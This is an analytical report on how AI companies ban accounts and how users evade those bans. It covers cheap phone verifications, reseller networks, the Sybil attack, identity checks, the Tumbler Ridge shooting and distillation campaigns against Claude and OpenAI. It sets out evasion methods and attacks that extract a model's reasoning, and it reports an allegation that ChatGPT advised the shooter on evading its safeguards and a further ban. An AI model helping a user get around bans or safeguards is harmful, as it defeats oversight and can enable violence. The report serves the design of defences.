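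The researchers also collected 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups. Fewer than 20 percent of these accounts lost access within 70 days, and as a group they had 13 times as many followers as the Islamic State accounts. This makes it more plausible that suspensions, rather than a general loss of interest in jihadist accounts, had kept the Islamic State accounts small. The comparison is imperfect because the second group was a convenience sample and Islamic State was losing territory at the time. A case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, describes a follow-up in which Twitter suspended 94 percent of the Islamic State accounts but only 10 percent of those supporting the Taliban.

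Alexander (2017), in *Digital Decay?*, found a similar pattern in 1,782 English-language accounts. Most lasted fewer than 50 days, and the network attracted fewer followers over time. She attributed the decline partly to suspensions and partly to the group's decision to move to encrypted messaging services.

### One day is enough for some purposes

The suspensions worked less well against supporters who only wanted to distribute links. On Monday 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts sending out that day's Islamic State propaganda. Fifty were throwaway accounts, created that evening, with no followers and no other use. By midnight on Tuesday, only 24 percent of the throwaways were still active, but supporters had opened a similar number of new accounts to distribute the next day's material.

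An account that lasts a day is useless for building a community, but it can still deliver a link.

Most people who misuse an AI assistant are more like the link distributors. They have no followers to lose, and they may get everything they wanted in one afternoon. Resellers have customers, but those customers normally deal with the reseller and may not notice when it replaces an account. The steady decline of the returning Twitter users is therefore a poor guide to what happens after a ban from ChatGPT or Claude.

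Speed matters more against a user who needs an account for only a few hours, because a suspension before the first post prevents far more than one three days later. Conway and colleagues quote Twitter's report for the first half of 2017, when the company suspended 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism. Its own tools flagged 95 percent of them, and it suspended 75 percent of those before their first tweet. Twitter can't have identified these accounts by their tweets, and probably used signs of bulk registration.

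### What an AI company can recognise

AI companies lack some of the signals that helped on these sites and have better versions of others.

| Signal | Where it helped | What an AI company has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Wikipedia pages | The user's requests | Innocent users ask about the same things |
| Writing style | Wikipedia edits | Prompts, often long ones | Much of the text may be pasted from elsewhere |
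| Name and profile | Wikipedia, Twitter | A name and email address | Easy to change, and no audience needs to recognise them |
| Social contacts | Twitter | Usually none | Chats are private |
| Reports by others | Reddit, Wikipedia | Few | Nobody else sees the conversation |
| Registration details | Twitter, probably | Phone, payment card or device | Innocent people can share them |

The subject of the requests is probably the most useful signal in the content itself for recognising a returning user. The longest-lived Wikipedia evaders kept returning to their old pages, and someone banned for seeking a particular piece of malware will have to ask for it again. Brown and colleagues' monitor already groups similar requests from different accounts. Uploaded files or a half-finished program could be even more revealing if the user carries them over from the old account.

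Recognising returning users by the subject of their requests works best when the requests are plainly forbidden, but the model can refuse those no matter who is asking. Knowing that a user has been banned before would help most with requests that look harmless by themselves, such as questions about networks from somebody who has already used the answers to break into one. Thousands of students and engineers ask the same questions, so a classifier would find it much harder to tell the evader from them. The Wikipedia test contained few innocent people who looked like evaders, because the comparison accounts had almost no pages in common with the parent account.

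Comparing newcomers with banned users by their writing would also reduce privacy. A company would have to keep the banned users' chats, or some record derived from them, and analyse the writing of everyone who signs up. Wikipedia edits are public, but chats with an AI assistant are private and can include details about people's health, work and families.

A company could still follow Twitch and respond to a suspected return with something milder than a ban. It might apply stricter safeguards to the new account for its first few weeks and have a reviewer decide what to do if the user breaks the rules again. Even this would require a strict threshold. In the invented example, the looser setting would apply those safeguards to 199,800 innocent users in every million to slow down 770 evaders. The stricter setting would affect 9,990 innocent users and 200 evaders.

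## The price of a replacement account and the checks that raise it

A company that can't recognise a returning user can still make it expensive to return. Economists worked out why this matters long before chatbots, by asking what happens to trust when anyone can abandon a name with a bad reputation and get a new one for free.

### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told false stories in an online group for people with eating disorders. After the group expelled her, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, was expelled again, and joined another group. Someone else deceived a support group for parents of premature babies for months. Afterwards, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

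Friedman and Resnick modelled this as a game in which many players meet in random pairs each round. Each player cooperates or defects, and scores as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

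Cooperation is easy to sustain if names are permanent. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who has behaved well, and defect for one round against anyone who has just cheated. A player who cheats gains 1 and then loses 2 in the next round, so anyone likely to still be playing then does better by cooperating.

This arrangement fails when players can change names freely, because a cheat can take the extra point, change names and be trusted as a newcomer. In theory, the players could deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating for good after anyone defects once, but a single malicious player or accidental defection would then end cooperation for everyone.

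What does work is to make newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer has to cooperate and the veteran defects with probability $q$. A veteran who cheats and comes back under a new name now has something to lose. In the next round the cheat will probably meet a veteran, and loses 2 if that veteran collects dues. The cheat has also given up the chance of collecting dues from a newcomer, which is worth 1. With many players and almost no mistakes, cheating stops paying when

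$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,[\,2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,] \ge 1$$

The first factor is the chance that the cheat is still playing, and the bracket adds up the two losses. If a tenth of the players leave each round, $q$ must be at least 58 percent. Veterans then cheat newcomers in more than half of their meetings, and even a newcomer who has done nothing wrong can expect to gain nothing from the first round. On average, players lose about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield.

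Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does appreciably better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. As long as new names are free, a community has to either treat newcomers worse than it would like or put up with people who keep coming back under new names.

A chatbot company faces the same choice every time somebody registers, although its users don't play against each other. It could impose dues by putting lower usage limits and stricter safeguards on every new account for the first few weeks. That might suit a chatbot better than it suits Wikipedia, since many evaders want an account for only an afternoon and would not wait. But the restrictions would also affect every honest newcomer, and an organised operation could prepare its accounts in advance.

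### Fees, deposits and permanent names

An entry fee has the same effect more openly. If a new name costs more than a player can gain by cheating under it, cheats have no reason to change names, and other players can trust newcomers immediately.

An entry fee is hard to set because money matters more to some people than to others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a unit of money is worth one point to poor players and a hundredth of a point to wealthy ones. A tenth of the players leave each round, so a player stays for ten rounds on average and can expect about 10 points if everyone cooperates. The fee has to be more than 100 units to stop a wealthy player from cheating for one extra point, and no poor player would pay that much. A fee that poor players could afford would be too small to deter wealthy ones.

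AI companies have a similar mix of customers. A $20 fee would keep some students from using a free assistant but would be a minor expense for an organised operation.

A deposit is fairer to honest users than a fee because they get it back when they leave. Friedman and Resnick mention deposits in a footnote but prefer fees, because a deposit needs a central authority to decide who has broken the rules. An AI company already makes that decision, but it would profit from its own mistaken bans unless somebody else held the money.

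The remaining remedy is to give each person one name they can't replace, which requires somebody to make sure that nobody gets a second name. Players can then return to the rule for permanent names, under which a single round of punishment is enough.

### One party with many identities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) is about computer networks that have no one in charge and protect themselves by spreading work or data over several machines. This protection fails if one party is secretly behind all of them, which Douceur called a Sybil attack. The paper proves that, without a central authority, such an attack is always possible except under conditions that no large network could meet.

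The proof covers the two ways members of such a network could check each other. One is to set a test that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that keeps an ordinary computer busy for an hour. Someone whose computer is $\rho$ times as powerful can then pass as up to $\rho$ members, and this limit holds only if everybody takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise, someone with even a modest computer can take one test after another and collect as many identities as they like.

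The other way is to let existing members vouch for new ones. If a newcomer needs $q$ members to vouch for it, a party that already controls $q$ identities can admit any number of others. Even a party with only an ordinary computer can gain several identities if the honest members don't coordinate their checks. For example, if there are 100 honest members and a newcomer needs ten of them, the party can approach them in ten separate groups of ten, using a different name with each.

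People sign up for AI assistants at different times, so a test of effort at registration has the weakness that Douceur identified. A central authority avoids this weakness, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It adds that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to do this by hand or in person, which is expensive, and also has to find and revoke lost or stolen certificates.

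An AI company has full authority over its accounts but doesn't know who is behind them. It therefore borrows knowledge from organisations that do.

| Check | Whose knowledge the company borrows | Main weakness | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Mobile networks | Suppliers sell verifications for cents | People without a number of their own |
| Payment card | Banks | Doesn't touch free accounts | People without a card, groups that share one |
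| Device | Device makers | Organised users have many devices | People who share a computer |
| Identity document | Governments | Borrowed, stolen or forged documents | People without papers, or afraid to show them |
| Personhood credential | Whoever issues it | People can sell theirs | People the issuer doesn't reach |

Douceur warned that a system relying on an outside organisation to distinguish its users can fail without notice, because that organisation may change its practices for unrelated reasons. One storage network of the time used internet addresses to tell its members apart, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have undermined that method.

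### Phone numbers

Many services send a code by text message before they open an account. Suppliers openly sell the use of phone numbers to receive these codes, so outsiders can see what it costs to pass the check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) introduced an index that tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 suppliers, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate the index. They published an analysis of prices for the year to July 2025 in *Science*.

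| Country of the number | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The university's announcement mentions social networks, dating and gaming apps, cryptocurrency exchanges, shops and streaming services, but no AI assistant. These prices are therefore a general guide to how much a phone check deters people, not the price of a ChatGPT or Claude account.

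Prices are low partly because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to Anton Dek, one of the study's lead authors, suppliers recover the cost of the card by selling verifications for apps in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from the rest. A company that adds a phone check today would probably face SIM cards that suppliers had already paid off by selling verifications for other platforms.

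The verifications don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large supplier and over 90 percent with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 at the lower rate and at most 29 cents at the higher one. Much of the gap comes from the kind of phone number the supplier uses. Virtual numbers, which exist only in software, are cheap to buy by the thousand, but they often carry data showing where they came from, and many platforms now reject them. Numbers on physical SIM cards look like any other customer's, but supplying them requires large banks of hardware.

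A platform can therefore raise the price by being stricter about which phone numbers it accepts. Google did this a decade earlier. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months and found that sellers relied heavily on free internet phone services. The market price of accounts fell by 30 to 40 percent until Google penalised verifications from the phone carriers that sellers abused most.

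The University of Cambridge researchers also found that the price of a fake account rose by 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. They found no such link on platforms like Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that other users of Telegram and WhatsApp can see which country a number comes from, so anyone trying to influence an election needs local numbers, while on Facebook a number from any country will do. AI assistants are more like Facebook in this respect, since only the company sees the user's number. A banned user can buy a number from whichever country is cheapest, unless the company requires the number to match the country where the person uses the account.

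Governments can affect the price too. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to outlaw SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this trade. Russia has banned third parties from registering accounts. By September 2025 suppliers had stopped offering Russian numbers, though suppliers in Russia still sell numbers from other countries.

The check is little trouble for an honest person with a phone. But it shuts out people who have no mobile number or who share one with their family, and it can block someone whose new number used to belong to a banned user.

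### What a banned AI user has to replace

Besides having to pass verification again, a banned user may lose saved chats, the assistant's memory of them, the rest of a paid month and any standing the account had built up. In November 2026 many people complained that OpenAI had closed their accounts. According to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, the real trouble for those affected was losing the prompts in their chat records, the context of half-finished projects and material for clients. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) included similar complaints about chats and memories, all unverified.

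None of these users had to win back an audience, which was the heaviest loss for the Islamic State supporters whom Twitter kept suspending.

The replacement cost, $R$, can be written as

$$R = v + u + wt$$

where $v$ is the price of passing the checks, $u$ is the unused part of a subscription that the company doesn't refund, and $t$ is the number of hours it takes to get back to the same position, each worth $w$ to the user. Take two invented people. One expects a ban, keeps nothing in a free account and needs six minutes to set up another. At 26 cents for a verification and $20 an hour, this person's replacement cost is $2.26.

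The other is a consultant on the $200 plan in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, which lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. A mistaken ban comes halfway through the month, and rebuilding the lost work takes ten hours at $50 an hour. Without a refund, the consultant loses $100 of subscription and $500 of work, so the replacement costs about $600, more than 250 times as much. The next month's subscription doesn't count, because the consultant would have paid for it anyway.

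A ban hurts people who never expected one the most. A determined user can keep the replacement cost, $R$, low by treating every account as temporary. If an account costs $2.26 to replace and the company detects 2 percent of violations, each violation costs the user less than 5 cents on average.

Companies could make older accounts more valuable than new ones, which is the principle behind Friedman and Resnick's dues. OpenAI did this, apparently for commercial reasons, when it reduced the usage included in its $200 plan. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October 2026, while most new ones got the lower allowance at the same price. Losing an account then meant losing the better terms. Such a benefit deters only people who have an older account to lose.

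Making chat history hard to recover would also make a banned account harder to replace, but mainly for people the ban isn't meant to deter. Anthropic therefore loses very little deterrence by letting banned users export their data.

### Payment cards and devices

Around the start of November 2026, OpenAI reportedly began limiting how many paid ChatGPT accounts people could use with one device or payment card. 机器之心 reported that the limits covered the Go, Plus and Pro plans and that affected users saw the message "Device limit reached". *ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, adds that logging out of one account doesn't make room for another. It also says that OpenAI has not published the thresholds and recognises devices by fingerprinting, which identifies a machine by its combination of technical characteristics.

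ctsd describes the target as people who run several subscriptions at about $20 a month side by side to get more usage without paying for a dearer plan. It considers the motive mainly commercial and objects to presenting the limits as a measure against abuse. Some users, according to 机器之心, took them instead as the start of a campaign against people with many accounts, with the bans a few days later as the next step. OpenAI had made no public statement about those bans by 8 November.

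Limits on the number of paid accounts per device and per card make it more expensive to operate on a large scale, but they do little to stop one person from coming back once. Suppose that OpenAI allowed three paid accounts per device and per card. A banned user with one earlier account could open another without reaching the limit. A reseller who wanted 20,000 paid accounts would need nearly 6,700 devices and as many cards.

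Limits on accounts per device or card would be more effective if a banned account still counted toward the limit, or if a ban used up the device's whole allowance. The banned person would then need new hardware or a new card, either of which costs far more than a phone verification. But anyone who bought that person's laptop second-hand would inherit the ban, and one person's misconduct could stop a whole family from using the assistant on a shared computer.

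A limit on paid accounts also doesn't apply to free ones, so it restricts users who need the strongest models or a lot of usage, but not those who want only a few answers.

App stores can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Why am I seeing a message that my subscription is associated with another account?* explains that people who try to subscribe on a phone may get an error if their Apple or Google Play account is already linked to a different ChatGPT account. OpenAI treats this as a billing problem for customers to fix, but it would also hinder a banned subscriber who tried to pay for a new account through the same Apple or Google Play account.

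Card limits have affected people with ordinary reasons for sharing. ctsd cites small education providers and advertising agencies that had bought several accounts on employees' cards or on one company card. If one of those accounts stops working, a whole team can lose access, and the IT department may never have known the account existed. ctsd recommends moving such teams to a centrally managed business plan, which works for an agency with a budget but less well for a volunteer group or a tutor with three students.

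The consultancy also points out that device identifiers are personal data under European law, so OpenAI needs a legal justification for processing them, and preventing fraud is a plausible one. The objection to secrecy is harder to answer completely, because a published threshold would help honest customers plan but would also let resellers know exactly how many devices to buy.

### Identity documents

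A passport or driving licence is much harder to replace than a phone number. The price index offers some indirect evidence of the effect of requiring documents. A verification in Japan costs about 19 times as much as one in the United States and 49 times as much as one in Britain. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification, but the figures don't separate the two effects.

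Even so, the Japanese price is under $5. A document check seems much less effective when one organisation does it once and a supplier can then resell the result to customers of hundreds of others. An AI company that checked documents itself would avoid this particular weakness, because every new account would need a document the company had not already seen.

In April 2025 OpenAI began to use such a check, asking some API customers for a government-issued document before they could use its most advanced models. Under its rules at the time, one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A person with one passport could verify about four organisations a year, whereas a person with a supply of phone numbers could open any number of accounts. The waiting period alone would delay a banned customer by up to three months. To keep them out longer, OpenAI would also have to record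 which documents belonged to banned customers.

Document checks work against ban evasion only if the company or a contractor keeps a record of banned people's documents, perhaps for years. Without that record, a document would show who somebody is but not whether the company had banned them before. Keeping the record is also the main privacy drawback of these checks.

People can evade document checks with borrowed, stolen or forged documents. When a company bans an account opened with a stolen identity, it may then refuse to serve the victim, which is why *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* says there must be a way to discover and revoke stolen identities. Document checks also exclude people who have no valid papers or whose country's documents the company doesn't accept.

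### One credential per person

To keep a banned person out, a company needs to know only that a new user is not that person, so it doesn't need a name. Several researchers have tried to let people prove they are unique without proving who they are. Such a proof is often called a personhood credential.

Friedman and Resnick described an early version, which they called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier, and explained it with an envelope and carbon paper. A user writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. An intermediary checks the signature, makes sure this person has never had a pseudonym for the service, and signs the outside too. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The user then opens the envelope and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

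In software, the user multiplies the new pseudonym's code by a random number before sending it, and removes that number after the intermediary has signed. Cryptographers call this a blind signature. The intermediary could still guess which user owns a pseudonym by watching which new one appears just after a request, so Friedman and Resnick advise users to wait a random time before using theirs.

If an AI company accepted only certified pseudonyms, anyone whose pseudonym it banned couldn't get another for that service. The intermediary wouldn't know what the person had asked the model, and the company wouldn't know the person's name. Each user would have a different pseudonym with each company, so a ban from ChatGPT wouldn't apply to Claude unless the two companies agreed to count as one service.

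The intermediary still has to recognise that two applications come from the same person, and the envelope doesn't help with that. In 2008, Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed giving people one pseudonym each at a social event they attend in person. If all the events took place at the same time, nobody could attend two. This satisfies Douceur's conditions for a test without a central authority, because everyone has one body and everyone takes the test at once. Attending an event to sign up for a chatbot would be inconvenient, though, especially for people who are ill, work shifts or live far away.

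Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, starts from the same complaint as Friedman and Resnick, that people with disposable identities can harass others and evade bans with few consequences for themselves. The paper examines verified pseudonyms as an institutional remedy, including versions based on "soulbound" tokens, digital certificates that the holder can't transfer.

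The owner of a token that can't be transferred can still type in somebody else's requests. Anyone who has no use for an AI assistant has a spare credential and might rent it out, so a replacement would cost whatever the cheapest willing person charged. Supply would still be more limited than for phone verifications, because each seller would have only one credential for a given service and would lose it when the company banned the buyer. The issuer would also have to handle lost credentials. If it replaces them too readily, banned users will falsely report losses, but if it refuses, an honest person with a broken phone loses access for good.

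### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most serious objection to any check that reveals a name. Friedman and Resnick pointed out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity, because members feared that people they knew would find out. Many people now ask AI assistants about similarly private matters, and a leak or a court order could expose them if the company holds both their passport and their chats.

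Defenders of identity checks can rightly reply that paying customers have usually already given the company a name on their payment card, but this doesn't cover people who use free accounts to avoid giving one. Blind signatures are a better reply in principle, though they don't hide what people reveal in their conversations, which can include their employer, town and symptoms.

The objection about access applies even to very light checks. The Community Data Science Collective's *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* examines 136 wikis that suddenly began to require accounts, a policy usually defended on the grounds that it deters vandals while still letting newcomers join quickly. Low-quality contributions fell, but most of the contributions lost were good ones. If choosing a username turns away that many well-meaning people, a request for a passport will probably turn away more. The comparison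 isn't exact, since a person correcting a wiki is doing a favour, while a person using an assistant wants something from it.

A company can reduce the harm by asking only some users for proof, such as those it suspects of evading a ban or those who want access to particularly dangerous capabilities. In the earlier invented example, a strict classifier flagged 200 evaders and 9,990 innocent people among a million new accounts. Banning everyone flagged would shut out all 9,990 innocent people. If the company instead asked everyone flagged for a document, and nine in ten of the innocent people complied, it would lose 999 of them, which is still about five for every evader flagged. Some of the evaders would also have a document to show.

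Checks that can't be evaded also make mistakes harder to escape. At present, someone wrongly banned can often open another account, even if the rules forbid it. With one credential for life, a mistaken ban would last until somebody at the company corrected it. In Friedman and Resnick's model, when names are permanent, players need to punish a cheat for only one round, because the cheat can't avoid the punishment by starting again. A company that could reliably recognise returning users might similarly limit the harm from mistaken bans by suspending people for a few weeks where it now bans them permanently, and keeping permanent bans for those who had shown that they would do serious harm.

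## Account bans at AI companies: the recorded cases

AI companies have published little about what happens after they ban someone. The most detailed account of a banned person returning involves a mass shooting in Canada. Organised evasion is best documented in cases where companies copied rivals' models.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, but she had also used a second account.

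Most of what OpenAI has disclosed about the ban is in a letter of 26 February from its vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the first account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

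According to the American magazine Mother Jones (2026), the system had flagged extensive activity in which the user described scenarios involving gun violence. A group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and the company's leaders then decided that the case did not warrant it.

OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who lose an account over violent activity and then open another, but it missed Van Rootselaar. The company found her second account only after the police had named her, and then passed it to them. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date she opened it, but Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that she did so after the ban. The timing matters because a system that compares new registrations with banned users would not check an account opened before the ban.

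OpenAI hasn't explained how the name led it to the account. The ban failed to keep out someone whose conversations had worried employees enough to discuss calling the police, but the late discovery doesn't prove that OpenAI overlooked something obvious. Searching for one named person is much easier than screening everyone who signs up, because investigators can check a few dozen possible matches by hand, while an automated system would produce that many for every banned user. One case isn't enough to tell how often banned users return undetected, and OpenAI hasn't said how many it catches.

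In the letter, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous, and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. It also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said ChatGPT would direct more users in distress to local help. OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police, because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

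British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" for the families, CP24 reported, and asked for a national minimum standard for reporting threats. In March, Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). By April, Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report (Narcity, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

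The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, accusing them of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints, alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

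In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter on getting around its own safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that the advice reportedly included tips on avoiding another ban. If so, OpenAI's own product helped a banned user evade its ban. However, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't describe its sources. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (2026) reports that the journalist was still seeking answers from OpenAI two days later.

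*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarises a further media report from November, which alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the shooting. At least some of those conversations presumably took place on the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first one eight months before the shooting. If so, the banned account's log would make it look as if the harmful use had stopped, although it had continued on the second account.

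The record doesn't show whether keeping Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT would have changed events. Without her second account, she could have used another company's model or none at all. She also had another outlet, an online game she had made that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall.

Recognising her return might have been more useful for the information it gave OpenAI than for cutting off her access again. The reviewers would have seen her new conversations and had another chance to call the police. A ban normally stops the company from seeing a person's conversations, which is a drawback when that person may be dangerous. It is also unknown whether the police would have acted on a report, and whether that would have been enough.

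The case is also a poor guide to banned users in general, because it became public only through the killings. As an invented example, suppose a company bans 5,000 people a year for violent conversations and two of them later attack somebody. If it reported everyone it banned, the police would receive 2,500 names for each attacker, most of them people who had written fiction or vented. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published real figures, and without them outsiders can't judge whether its old threshold was unreasonable at the time or only looks so now.

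### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms prohibit competitors from distilling theirs. In the February 2026 report that described 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

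| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading of answers | Request data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request data matching senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing of its product plans |

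Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who spread the requests across many accounts and several cloud platforms. One reseller network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to recognise. According to the legal website Just Security, new accounts replaced banned ones "within hours". Anthropic confirms the replacement in its post but doesn't say how quickly it happened.

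On average, each fraudulent account produced nearly 700 exchanges, so replacing the accounts would cost little per exchange. American phone verifications for Facebook from the Cambridge researchers' less reliable supplier cost $1.24 per working account. If a Claude account cost the same, replacing all 24,000 once would cost about $30,000, or less than a fifth of a cent per exchange. The real price is probably higher, since some of these accounts needed a payment method and somebody had to manage them, but even ten times as much would be under two cents per exchange.

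MiniMax's behaviour also suggests that its supply of accounts was secure. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Large networks of accounts are easier to notice than one returning person. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. Van Rootselaar had at least two accounts and no reported reason to coordinate them. Anthropic couldn't keep distillers out even after recognising thousands of their accounts, but OpenAI might have kept Van Rootselaar out for months if it had recognised her.

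None of the three companies appears to have replied publicly to Anthropic's report. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. The Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Arámburo quoted the memo's claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third parties that disguised the source of the requests. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to requests for comment on the memo, and that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation hadn't ended it.

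A separate House investigation similarly found that Chinese users and companies kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American AI companies tightened their controls, according to the security association ASIS International.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the list of accused companies. Their joint advisory (2026) describes systems that automatically switch to another route when an AI company blocks one, so customers of these systems may not notice a ban.

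The agencies recommend that AI companies share information about these networks and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers. Changing answers has an advantage over a ban because an operator who is banned knows which account to replace, but may not notice slightly worse answers that spoil the data being collected. According to the advisory, however, distillers run quality checks to detect such measures. Customers wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing why and have nothing to appeal, whereas banned customers at least know they have lost their accounts.

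OpenAI also reported a distillation campaign against its models on 30 September. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators wanted the models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI normally withholds. They didn't break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this link. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, placed the accusation in the context of growing tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

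By November, OpenAI was closing thousands, sometimes tens of thousands, of accounts a week for coordinated distillation. It now bans whole networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on a post that OpenAI had just published. OpenAI says it aims to make distillation slower and more expensive, and to leave distillers with less material. This is more realistic than trying to shut them out, but the number of closed accounts can't show whether it is working. The distillers' costs would show that, but OpenAI can't observe them directly.

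The same post gives a more impressive figure for a defence that doesn't depend on accounts. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about two attempts per success at the old rate and 500 at the new one. Opening another account doesn't help, because the defence is equally strong on every account.

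Real distillers may do better than the test suggests. OpenAI used six AI models as attackers, and people with months to work on the problem may find methods those models didn't. Distillers can also still train on the final answers. In an OpenAI experiment that 新智元 describes, copies of one model trained on full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests than copies trained on summaries and answers. Protecting the reasoning therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, the value of each fraudulent account to distillers.

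### Buying access from a reseller

Ordinary people can use resellers too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies services it calls shadow APIs, which use their own keys to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. These services don't disclose how they obtain that access, and they serve countries where the models' developers don't sell.

To find these services, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two big AI conferences in 2024. Ninety-two used a language model through an API, and 21 of those, about 23 percent, used a shadow API. The researchers then searched code on GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new services. They found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

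This method finds researchers, many of them at Chinese institutions, so it can't measure how many banned users buy reseller access. It shows that the reseller market is easy to find and that many of its customers are hiding only their location.

Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, so customers of those services are trusting an unidentified person with whatever is in their requests. Only one of the 17 has a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

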